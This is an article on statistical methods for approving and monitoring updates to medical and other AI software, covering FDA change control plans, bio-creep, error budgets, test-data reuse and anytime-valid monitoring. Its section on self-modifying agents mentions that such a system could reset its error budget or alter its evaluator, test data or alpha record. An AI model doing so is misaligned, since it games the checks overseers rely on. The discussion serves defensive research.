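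The guidance does not give numbers. Suppose the original version detects 90% of episodes, the margin is 3 percentage points, and the manufacturer tests each update on 1,000 new episodes at a one-sided alpha of 2.5%. To pass, an update must detect at least 891 episodes. An unacceptable update with a true sensitivity of 87% would pass 2.5% of the time, and an update with the same sensitivity as the original would pass about 84% of the time.

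The test for false alarms doesn't add to the 2.5%, because an update has to pass both tests, and one that misses too many episodes still has to pass the sensitivity test. The second test does reduce power, since a good update can now fail either one.

A fixed baseline of 90% can be misleading if the patients change. Suppose the new episodes are easier to recognize, and the original version would detect 95% of them while the update detects 91%. The update would usually pass, although it is four points worse than the original on the same patients. This is the time-trend problem from response-adaptive trials. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each update with both the original version and the latest one, and running all three on the same new cases would solve this problem.

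Several versions of a program can analyze the same recording, an advantage that drug trials rarely have because each patient usually receives only one treatment. Suppose two versions each detect 90% of episodes and disagree on 4% of them. With 1,000 shared episodes, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points if each version had its own 1,000. But the manufacturer needs to know the right answer for every case, including those that the old version missed. The FDA also asks whether errors in the reference diagnoses tend to coincide with the device's own errors, as they might if the doctors who made those diagnoses had relied on its alarms.

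Comparing each update with the original also limits bio-creep, because a series of small losses eventually exceeds the margin. Section 515C applies the same idea to competing devices. Many devices reach the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an older device. If the older device has a PCCP, the new device must be compared with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the comparator only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

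None of this limits the total error over a series of updates. The guidance calls for a statistical test of each change and of the combined effect of the planned changes, but it sets no alpha for a single update, no limit on the number of attempts, and no limit on the chance that at least one bad update passes. In the intensive care example, if a manufacturer followed its plan perfectly and tested twelve updates, each with a true sensitivity of 87%, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would pass.

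The FDA does recognize one risk of repeated testing. It asks how a manufacturer that reuses test data will prevent its developers from learning too much about them. Sun and colleagues' experiment with stored test data showed that this risk is real. But the guidance sets no limit on reuse and leaves the manufacturer to address the risk. A manufacturer could propose a limit on total error in its own plan, and the FDA could consider it when reviewing the device.

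### Authorized devices and continuous learning

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020, was one of the first devices with a change control plan. It shows a nurse or other user how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA's regulation for this type of device requires the manufacturer to have a protocol for future changes. The protocol must state how large a change has to be to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must also state which metrics, acceptance criteria and analyses apply to changes within its scope. The guidance on change control plans, which appeared in draft three years later, has the same main elements.

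Outsiders may not be able to calculate the error rate of such a plan. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, tests and performance requirements, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Without the margin, the sample size and the number of updates, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for the intensive care software.

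The guidance covers both continuously learning and periodically updated devices. For updates that software makes automatically, the FDA suggests that manufacturers limit how far the device can change, and strongly encourages them to discuss the plan with the agency first. No device that keeps retraining itself on new patients appears to have received authorization by early December 2026. In the title of Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026), which is about GE HealthCare's MIM Contour software, "self-updating" may mean only that the company can release new versions without a new application, not that the software retrains itself.

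The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, comes closer. It sets the first doses from the patient's weight, then keeps adjusting them in response to the patient's blood sugar. The FDA calls an algorithm locked if the same input always gives the same output, so whether the iLet is locked depends on whether past readings count as part of the input. The rule for adjusting the doses stays the same, so the manufacturer could test it as a whole, as investigators do in a trial of a learning policy. A device that rewrites its own model would need either a similar test of its update rule or a new test for every update.

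Testing every update would limit how fast a device could learn. Suppose 50 hospitals use the intensive care software and each has one episode of instability a day. If they share one model, the manufacturer collects 1,000 new test episodes every 20 days. If each hospital has its own version, collecting 1,000 episodes for each version takes almost three years. The guidance allows local versions, but a manufacturer that wanted to update them monthly would have to accept a much wider margin or find a way to use evidence from other hospitals.

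### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, must show in a conformity assessment that their systems meet the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

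Like a PCCP, Article 43(4) lets a manufacturer make pre-specified changes without a new assessment, but it is much less detailed. It doesn't require a comparison with the original version, specify what happens when an update fails, or set a limit on error. The exemption covers only assessment under the AI Act, so a manufacturer still has to follow the EU's separate rules on changes to medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to August 2028 at the latest.

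The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) began by publishing five joint principles with the FDA and Health Canada in October 2023. Under these, a plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. Unlike section 515C, the principles don't by themselves exempt a change from review. In October 2026, US and UK officials were still discussing how to adapt their frameworks to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

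More countries may adopt such plans. In 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, finalized a document on how agencies can introduce the plans and what manufacturers should include in them, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports. The document covers only software, according to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

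### Whether plans are too narrow

Some commenters on the draft guidance asked the FDA to allow more types of change. In the 2019 discussion paper, the changes that a manufacturer might specify in advance had included changes in intended use, such as extending a program from adults to children. But Section 515C requires a device to stay within its intended use, and the FDA generally also wants it to keep the same indications, meaning the conditions and patients for which it is authorized.

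The guidance's examples show how strict this is. In one, the manufacturer of the intensive care software finds that a retrained version can predict instability before it starts, but needs a new application to claim this. In another, a program that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays learns to recognize a collapsed lung with the same accuracy, which also requires a new application. In a third, retraining improves a shoulder ultrasound program for a subset of children whom its indications already cover. The manufacturer can't advertise the improvement without a new application, because the plan didn't mention it.

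The FDA's position is easiest to defend in the third case. If a manufacturer can search its results for subgroups that improved and then claim those improvements, some of them will be due to chance. A trial sponsor who picks the best subgroup at an interim analysis has the same problem. If the plan had named the children's subgroup and a test for it, the manufacturer could have made the claim without a new application. New uses are harder to plan for because they bring new risks. A collapsed lung may need urgent treatment, so the test for a feeding tube program doesn't show how many missed collapsed lungs would be acceptable.

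This defense works less well for generative AI, which produces text or images and can perform many tasks that its developers never listed. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Many devices that did would rely on another company's general-purpose model, which that company might update for reasons unrelated to medicine. The device manufacturer couldn't describe the update in advance and might not know when it happened.

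The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change FDA policy. According to Covington, the agency asked how manufacturers could use contracts and technical controls to detect and respond to such updates. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

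A manufacturer could already handle some of these updates by pre-specifying the test instead of the change. It could keep the old model in service, test each new one on fresh cases from a fixed set of medical tasks, and switch only if the new model passed. Like a combination test, this would not require anyone to know how or why the other company had changed its model. But it would cover only the tasks in the set, and the manufacturer would need a contract that kept the old model available until the test ended.

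## Error budgets for a stream of AI updates

The FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no limit on the total error over a series of updates. A developer who wants such a limit has to spread one error budget over a sequence of tests with no fixed length, because updates may continue for as long as the product is sold. Even with such a limit, a program can get steadily worse when no update is wrongly approved.

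### Bio-creep

Suppose a chest X-ray program detects 90% of pneumonia cases, and its developer approves any update whose detection rate is at most one percentage point below that of the version it replaces. Ten updates in a row are each 0.9 points worse than the version before. Approving each one is correct under the rule, but together they lower the detection rate to 81%. This is called bio-creep, a term from trials that test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, after which the new drug may become the comparator for the next. A stricter alpha would not prevent this, because alpha limits the approval of updates that exceed the margin, and all ten were within it.

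Random variation in the test results slows the decline, because an update that is truly 0.9 points worse will seldom produce strong enough evidence that its loss is below one point. With 10,000 shared test cases, versions that disagree on 4% of them, and a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, such an update would pass only about 7% of the time. But an update that is 0.5 points worse would pass about 70% of the time, so a long series of smaller losses is the more realistic danger.

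How far the program can fall depends on what the developer compares each update with. If it starts at 90%, improves to 95% and then begins to decline, a one-point margin allows the following:

| Each update must be within one point of | Lowest detection rate that correct approvals allow |
|---|---|
| The latest version | No limit |
| The original version | 89%, possibly in a single update |
| Both the latest and the original | 89%, in steps of up to one point |
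| Every version approved so far | 94% |

The third rule, which matches the FDA's guidance, protects the original performance but not later improvements. A developer could instead set the margin to zero and require every update to show an improvement. That would prevent bio-creep on a single measure, but it would also block an update that only made the program faster or cheaper.

### An automatic approval policy

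The FDA's 2019 discussion paper did not specify how a manufacturer should decide which updates to release. Feng, Emerson and Simon proposed an "automatic algorithmic change protocol" for this decision in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). At each time point, such as the end of each month, the developer proposes a new model. The protocol tests it on patient data collected after the proposal to determine whether to approve it. The developer may use all earlier results and may propose any model, even a worse one.

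An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and worse by no more than a set margin on the others. For a diagnostic program, the measures are usually sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the program correctly clears). This rule lets a developer trade a little sensitivity for a gain in specificity, but a series of such trades can leave both lower than at the start. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore call an approval bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version.

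They define two ways to measure error. The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the last 15 time points. The bad approval ratio divides that number by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, which are approved models that have also passed a test of being strictly better than the previous benchmark. The ratio uses benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. A similar ratio covers models that wrongly become benchmarks.

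Their policy for limiting the bad approval count combines three methods:

- A group sequential test gives each proposal several chances to pass as data arrive, up to a maximum waiting time.
- Gatekeeping compares the proposal with earlier versions one at a time, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. Every comparison can use the proposal's full share of alpha, because a bad proposal has to get past the first version against which it is unacceptable.
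- Alpha-investing treats alpha as wealth that the protocol can spend and earn back. Each proposal uses some of it, and the protocol recovers that amount when the test leaves the window.

The policy for the ratios also gains alpha each time a new benchmark is found, so a developer with a record of real improvements faces less strict tests.

Feng, Emerson and Simon compared these policies with four simpler ones. They ran each scenario 50 times, with a margin of five points, a total alpha of 0.2 and a window of 15 time points. Two of the simpler policies test updates, and these used an alpha of 0.05 for each test. The first two result columns show specificity at the end of the simulation, and the last two show its average over time.

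| Policy | Proposals get steadily worse (final) | Proposals rise and fall (final) | Retraining on growing data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Not shown | 71.2% | 92.8% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.9% | 80.1% | 87.9% | 77.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.8% | 74.9% | 88.4% | 77.8% |
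| Limit the bad approval count | 78.1% | 79.9% | 85.8% | 75.3% |
| Limit the bad approval ratios | 78.2% | 79.9% | 85.8% | 75.7% |

In the first scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. When the policy compared proposals only with the latest version, about nine updates passed, and both measures fell by about seven points. In the second scenario, comparing with the original was more dangerous. About 42 updates passed, and the bad approval count was 6.3. The policies with error control avoided both failures.

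The stricter tests delay improvements. When the developer retrained on growing data, average specificity under these tests was about two percentage points lower than with the simple comparisons and seven points lower than with no tests. By the end, however, every policy that allowed updates had reached a specificity of about 95% or 96%, because a later, larger improvement eventually passed even a strict test.

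These results are encouraging but limited. A policy with no bad approvals in 50 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 6%. An alpha of 0.2 is far looser than a drug trial's, and it applies to each window separately. A developer that proposed monthly updates for five years would go through four windows, so the guarantee would allow 0.8 bad approvals on average. Feng, Emerson and Simon concede that controlling error indefinitely would slow good updates too much. They suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

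The guarantee also assumes a constant population and data source. For example, the maker of ContaCT, an FDA-authorized program that detects blocked arteries in brain scans, might improve it by adding information from patients' records, but what doctors record changes over time. Combination tests can still control the error if the population changes but the models keep the same ranking. A change in the ranking can make a bad update look good at a particular moment, and error control broke down in the simulations where this happened.

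Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, replaced the assumption of a constant population with a limit on how fast the population can change. The method gives weights to many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and shifts weight towards those that would have worked best so far. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0.1 for declining, and the margin is 0.02, the average penalty will be at most 0.12. This is a weaker guarantee than a limit on bad approvals, since a program that declined every case would satisfy it. The method also needs a correct diagnosis for every patient in the monitoring data.

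### Making alpha last forever

A developer can control the familywise error rate over an endless sequence of tests by giving each one a share of alpha from a series with a finite sum. For example, the shares can be proportional to 1/i², where i is the number of the test. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, a total alpha of 0.05 gives

αᵢ = 0.05 × 6/(π²i²).

The chance of at least one false approval is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it never exceeds 5%. This holds however the tests depend on one another, as long as each is valid at its own level. *Online multiple testing with super-uniformity reward* (2021) calls this approach alpha-spending too, although here the developer divides alpha among different hypotheses rather than among repeated looks at one hypothesis.

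The shares shrink quickly. The next table assumes the developer uses just enough data to give the first test 80% power to detect some useful improvement.

| Test | Alpha | Power with the same amount of data | Data needed to keep 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 80% | 1 times |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 61% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 38% | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 24% | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 4% | 3.9 times |

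With a fixed amount of data, the developer would soon be unable to release even good updates. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) call the end point of this process "alpha-death" in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*. But the last column shows that the hundredth test needs only about four times as much data as the first, even though its alpha is 10,000 times smaller. A popular service that collects results automatically could gather that much data, but a hospital program that needs a specialist to confirm every diagnosis might not be able to.

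Another option is to accept some bad approvals as long as they remain a small share of all approvals. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of rejected null hypotheses that were true, which here is the expected share of approvals that were bad. In 2008 Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced alpha-investing, which controls a similar rate, the expected number of bad approvals divided by roughly the expected number of all approvals. Later methods control the false discovery rate itself.

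Ramdas and colleagues improved one of these, called LORD. It starts with a small error budget, adds to it after each approval, and spreads each amount over the tests that follow. With a target rate of 5%, an initial budget of half that, and the same 1/i² weights, the tenth test would have an alpha of about 0.00015 if none of the first nine updates had passed, 0.015 if only the ninth had, and 0.047 if all nine had. The last figure is more than 150 times the level under the convergent series.

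| Method | What it limits | Condition on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent series | Chance of any bad approval, ever | Each test is valid at its own level |
| Alpha-investing | Expected bad approvals relative to expected approvals | Each test stays valid given all earlier decisions |
| LORD, as improved by Ramdas and colleagues | Expected share of approvals that are bad | P-values are independent |

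*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes the familywise error rate as typical for confirmatory clinical work and the false discovery rate as the usual choice for large-scale testing in genomics and brain imaging. A few false leads do little damage when a geneticist screens thousands of genes, because the geneticist can check the promising ones in a further experiment, whereas an AI update goes straight to its users.

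A 5% false discovery rate would allow about five bad updates in every 100 approvals, and it would count an update that made the program slightly slower the same as one that caused it to miss strokes. Approving good updates also makes it easier for later bad ones to pass. In the LORD example, the first nine updates might have been trivial improvements and the tenth dangerous, but the tenth would still have up to a 4.7% chance of passing. Ramdas and colleagues call a run of bad decisions made possible by past success "piggybacking". They propose giving old approvals less weight over time and using penalty weights to make some errors count more than others.

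Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, also show how to limit the chance that the share of bad approvals exceeds a chosen value. This is stronger than limiting the average share, but a fatal error still counts as only one approval among many. The familywise error rate is therefore the better choice for updates that could cause serious harm. A developer could combine the two by using a convergent series to test the hypothesis that an update is dangerous, and controlling the false discovery rate for claims that it is an improvement.

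### When every update faces the same test data

All these methods need a valid p-value for each update, which is easiest to get from fresh data. But test cases with reliable diagnoses are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse them. Even if developers never train a model on the test cases, the test results influence which changes they keep. For example, an irrelevant feature of the X-rays may happen to be more common among the sick patients in the test set. An update that relies on this feature passes, the developer builds on that version, and later versions rely on the feature even more.

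Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploits this. The simulation started with the best possible model, so no change could improve it. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, each at an alpha of 10%, changing the weights of irrelevant variables and going further in any direction that passed. In 75% of the runs, at least one inferior model passed. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Reusing the data does not explain all of this, since 50 uncorrected tests at 10% would produce many false approvals on fresh data too.

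One remedy is the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. It adds random noise to the test results, so the developer can see large differences between models but not the peculiarities of individual cases. Its guarantees require a lot of data or a lot of noise, which makes it impractical for most medical test sets.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead tell the developer only whether each update passed, so the developer's next proposal can depend on the test data only through the earlier answers. In principle, one could therefore list in advance the model the developer would propose after every possible series of passes and failures. For 15 updates, the list would have one model for the first test, two for the second, four for the third and so on, or 32,767 in total. Every model on the list is fixed before anyone looks at the test data, so its p-value is valid,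 and a Bonferroni correction for the whole list controls the error. If each answer were a score with 100 possible values, the list would grow to about 10²⁸ models.

The correction is severe because it reserves alpha for thousands of models that the developer will never propose. Recycling makes it less severe by moving the alpha from each update that passes to the tests that follow. A developer who expected every update to pass could test the first at the full 10%, reuse all of it for the second if the first succeeded, and continue until the first failure. Feng, Pennello and colleagues also account for how similar successive versions are, since near-identical models tend to make the same errors. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 opportunities for an update, developers won approval for an average of two updates with the ordinary Bonferroni correction, 4.5 with recycling, and 5.5 with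 the group's best method. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with the ordinary correction. The methods ranked the same way on real intensive care data, with smaller differences.

The developer cannot learn why an update failed from a yes or no alone. A manufacturer that examines the failed cases one by one, to check whether faulty data caused the failure, receives far more information than that and should replace at least those cases before the next test.

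Four of the six people who wrote this paper worked at the FDA, which also funded it. According to the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, the project began in December 2020 to inform the design of change control plans, but the guidance on those plans does not require this method.

### Agents that modify themselves

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same ideas to AI systems that propose their own updates. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds on Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test and uses a convergent series to divide a total alpha among the tests. It cites Feng, Emerson and Simon's work as a main predecessor. The system must set aside the alpha for each test before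 it sees any results, and must count tests that fail or are interrupted. It must not be able to reset the budget by restarting the program, or to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much alpha it has used.

Their experiments raise doubts about how much the budget itself contributes. In one, a system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. When it adopted every change that looked good on eight tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With a budget of 5%, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the system needed almost nine times as many evaluations. Testing every change at 5% with no overall budget also produced no errors and took fewer evaluations. In simulations with artificial data, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from nearly 4% to 0.2% or less, but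 almost all the errors it prevented were harmless changes with no effect. It also blocked useful updates. The power to detect a small improvement fell from 29% at an alpha of 5% to under 5% at the alpha allotted to the tenth test.

Wu and colleagues also show when such a system must eventually stop improving. Suppose no test result is ever more than 1,000 times as likely for a good update as for a useless one. Then an update's chance of passing is at most 1,000 times its alpha. With a total alpha of 0.05, the expected number of approvals is at most 50, even if the system runs forever. To keep improving, the system has to collect more evidence for later tests.

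They tried the full procedure on an image classifier, but only for two updates. One raised accuracy by about 12 points and passed. The other made no measurable difference on the confirmation images and failed. Both tests used random samples from the same pool of about 50,000 images. New draws give a valid test of accuracy on that pool, but not on images from elsewhere.

Most work on language models changes the harness (the prompts, tools and code around a model) and not the model. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) built a coding agent with a fixed error budget and tests that remain valid however often the system checks them. With two strong models, the complete system solved four or five more of 52 software tasks than a control version did. But Sengupta left the test for harness changes out of these runs because it took too long, so the results do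 not show whether the budget works. Sengupta also leaves open whether the guarantees hold when an agent generates the data used to judge its next version.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent's improvements can accumulate reliably, the reverse of bio-creep. Its rule approves a change only if the gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh any possible losses on tasks it used to complete, after allowing for measurement error. If the error probabilities of all the tests add up to at most 5%, then with 95% probability the agent's total improvement is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step. However, the rule limits how high the agent's success rate can rise. For an agent that fails 5% of its tasks, a permitted average change of two points on the tasks it completes and a measurement error of three points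 put the ceiling at 95.1%, above which no remaining gain is large enough to pass. Cai and colleagues propose measuring each change's actual losses instead of assuming the worst, which allows further progress.

Such losses seem to be common. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let language model agents write new rules for themselves after failures, then replayed earlier sessions to test each rule. Of the 383 rules that failed the replay test, 211 fixed the original problem but made something else worse. Some of these losses may have been noise, because each test replayed at most five sessions and the agents' behavior varies between runs. The researchers also retest the whole set of rules together, since rules that pass individually can still interfere with one another, but they set no limit on the total error.

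When an evaluation has only a few tasks, even a perfect result can miss the threshold set by an error budget. One experiment in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) used eight validation tasks to evaluate changes to a coding agent. If the old version failed all eight and the new one solved them all, the p-value from a simple paired test would be 1/256, or about 0.004. That is low enough for the first two tests in the 1/i² series, but not for the third. To pass the tenth test, an update would need to solve at least 12 tasks that the old version failed, and fail none that the old version solved.

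## Monitoring a deployed policy at every moment

Error budgets limit how many bad updates a developer approves, but a correctly approved policy can still perform badly later. Its users may change, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or the policy may keep learning. Group sequential plans suit comparisons with a planned end, but this kind of monitoring usually has none. Anytime-valid inference doesn't need a planned end, and its guarantees hold however often people check the results.

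### Betting against the null hypothesis

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process refunds and will tolerate a failure rate of at most 1%. The null hypothesis is now that the policy is acceptable, meaning that every run has at most a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened in earlier runs. Rejecting it means raising an alarm, so a type I error is a false alarm.

An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets on every run that the failure rate is really 2%. Each result multiplies the bettor's wealth by the ratio of its probability at 2% to its probability at 1%. A failure doubles the wealth (0.02/0.01), and a success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

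0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1,

so the game is fair. If the true rate is lower, the bettor loses money on average.

This wealth is an example of an e-process, a quantity that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever rule decides when to stop. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, build a whole theory of testing and estimation on such games. Its central result is an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, then

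P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching $20. If that happened more than one time in 20, the average final wealth would exceed $1, which is impossible in a game that is fair or unfavorable to the bettor. The company can therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches $20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. It may stop watching for any reason, including an instruction from management (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020, *The Safe Logrank Test*).

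After 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the wealth is 2²⁰ × (0.98/0.99)⁹⁸⁰, or about 50, and the alarm sounds. With 10 failures instead, the wealth is about 0.04. The next table shows how many failures trigger the alarm at various points, and how many a single test would need if the company had planned to look only at that point.

| Runs so far | Failures that trigger the alarm | Failures needed in a single planned test at 5% |
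|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 |
| 500 | 12 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 77 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 149 | 118 |

The limit on false alarms holds as long as no run has more than a 1% chance of failing, given everything that came before. The failure rate doesn't have to be constant and the runs don't have to be independent, so the agent can keep learning and behave differently every day. The bettor may also change the bet between runs, as long as each bet is placed before that run's result arrives.

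The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each observation, that with 95% probability all contain the true value. To build one, a statistician runs a separate bet against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates for which the bettor's wealth has never reached 20. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at a single sample size planned in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the ordinary interval uses its whole allowance for error at one sample size, while the sequence spreads it over infinitely many. The sequence's intervals are therefore wider. A common type extends about 3.0 standard errors either side of the estimate at the sample size for which it is tuned, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary width would take about 2.4 times as much data.

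### The price of looking at any time

Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, compared the power of an e-process with that of an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary in simulated trials of up to 200 patients per arm, in which 30% of patients recovered on the control and 45% on the treatment. With 20 looks and a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, the boundary had 86% power and the e-process had 72%. With five looks, the gap widened to 87% against 69%. When the treatment raised the recovery rate by only 10 percentage points, power with five looks was 55% for the boundary and 26% for the e-process.

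Much of this loss occurs because the e-process does not use all of its allowed false positive rate. With 20 looks, the rate was only 1.2%, because the e-process reserves some alpha for patients after the 200th, whom the trial will not enroll. Power also depends on the size of the bet. The best strategy in the main example staked 31% of the bettor's wealth on each pair of patients. Staking 10% cut the power to 12%, and staking 50% cut it to 59%. A poorly chosen stake can therefore leave the test with too little power to be useful, but it does not raise the false positive rate above its limit.

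Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the group sequential test's power fell to 10% when they looked at the data after every pair of patients, while the e-process reached 75%. The 10% is probably an artifact. The group sequential test had an error rate of 4.3% in that simulation, although they had tried to set it to 2.5%. The 4.3% and the 10% match the chance that the first two treated patients recover and the first two controls do not, which is 4.4% without an effect and 9.9% with one. In that case the estimated variance is zero and Z is infinite, so the test rejects whatever the threshold. The calibration seems to have raised the threshold so high that no other result could reach it. A group sequential test that ignored the first few patients should lose little power from frequent looks.

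The extra sample size that always-valid methods require depends on whether one measures the maximum or the average. According to Spotify, group sequential boundaries add only a few percent to the maximum sample size, whereas always-valid confidence sequences can require 50% more. But ter Schure and colleagues found that while their e-process for survival trials required a larger planned size, its average size was competitive with O'Brien-Fleming spending because trials could stop early. Always-valid tests lose some of their advantage when a company's data arrive in daily batches. In Spotify's simulations with 14 looks, even a Bonferroni correction had 75% power, slightly more than any of the always-valid tests.

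Trial statisticians disagree about whether monitoring at every moment has to reduce power. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) give an example with 100 observations in which an ordinary test has 91% power and a standard sequential test has 79%, or 47% if it must estimate the effect size from the data as they arrive. They show how to turn any valid test with a fixed maximum sample size into an anytime-valid one that gives the same answer at the end. After each observation, the statistician recalculates Müller and Schäfer's conditional error, which is the probability, given the data so far, that the final test will reject the null hypothesis if it is true.

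Anytime validity requires no sacrifice, but stopping before the result is certain requires giving up a little alpha. In one of their examples, the probability passed 99.9% after 77 observations, but an extreme final observation could still have changed the result. If investigators run the final test at 4.5% and stop once the probability reaches 90%, the total error is at most 4.5%/0.9, or 5%. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) develops a stopping rule of this kind and reports near-optimal power. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, 2026) instead chooses the bets to maximize power for a fixed maximum sample size. All three approaches need such a maximum, which a deployed policy usually lacks.

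Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, leading advocates of e-values, accept part of the criticism in their *Authors' Reply to the Discussion of 'Safe Testing'* (2025), agreeing that classical methods have more power when investigators restrict in advance when they may stop. Their main aim was to let evidence accumulate from one study to the next, even if the first result prompted the second study. E-values make this easy because investigators can multiply the e-values from successive studies of the same null hypothesis. Researchers used the approach in trials of whether the tuberculosis vaccine BCG protects against COVID-19, according to *ALL-IN meta-analysis*. They set a demanding threshold of 400, and the e-values never came close to it. The final value for infections in the Dutch trial was about 1.9.

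Brannath and Fischer add that e-values let decision-makers choose the significance level after seeing the data while still limiting their average loss. If a treatment turned out to have worrying side effects, they could demand stronger evidence that it worked. In the refund example, an engineer might investigate at a wealth of 20, while a manager waited for 100 before withdrawing the agent. However, Brannath and Fischer also show that many e-value tests leave some of their alpha unused, and that rewriting them as combination tests can increase their power with no drawback.

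For a confirmatory trial with a fixed budget, the critics have the better case. Each patient is expensive, the protocol sets a maximum, and a committee can keep to an approximate schedule. Sokolova and Sokolov themselves recommend group sequential methods for such trials, with an e-process run alongside for unplanned looks. With a deployed policy, results are often cheap and nobody knows when monitoring will end, so the e-process's lower power is usually worth accepting.

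### Detecting harmful changes

Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. Many of these alarms can be unnecessary, because the model may still perform well on the new data. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) instead proposes testing whether the model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the user sets.

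The method compares two bounds. Before release, the developer tests the model on a fixed set of labeled cases and calculates an upper bound on its error rate. After release, a confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the error rate in use. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

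In one simulation with 1,000 test cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. If a model made errors on 10% of the test cases and the tolerance was 5 points, the alarm would sound only after the lower bound passed 17.5%, even though any true error rate above 15% counts as harmful. A larger test set before release would narrow this gap.

One experiment tested the method on a neural network trained to read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. The images arrived in batches of 50, and each test was repeated 50 times. Clean images showed no decline. Of several kinds of distortion, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, though people would arguably find it the mildest. A second experiment used a classifier that listed several possible labels for each photograph and was supposed to miss the right one at most 10% of the time.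 Of three levels of fog, only the thickest consistently raised the miss rate by more than 5 points.

For comparison, the experiments also included bets against the hypothesis that the data had not changed at all. These bets reacted in much the same way to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. When harmful data were present from the first day, the bets did not grow, because nothing changed afterwards.

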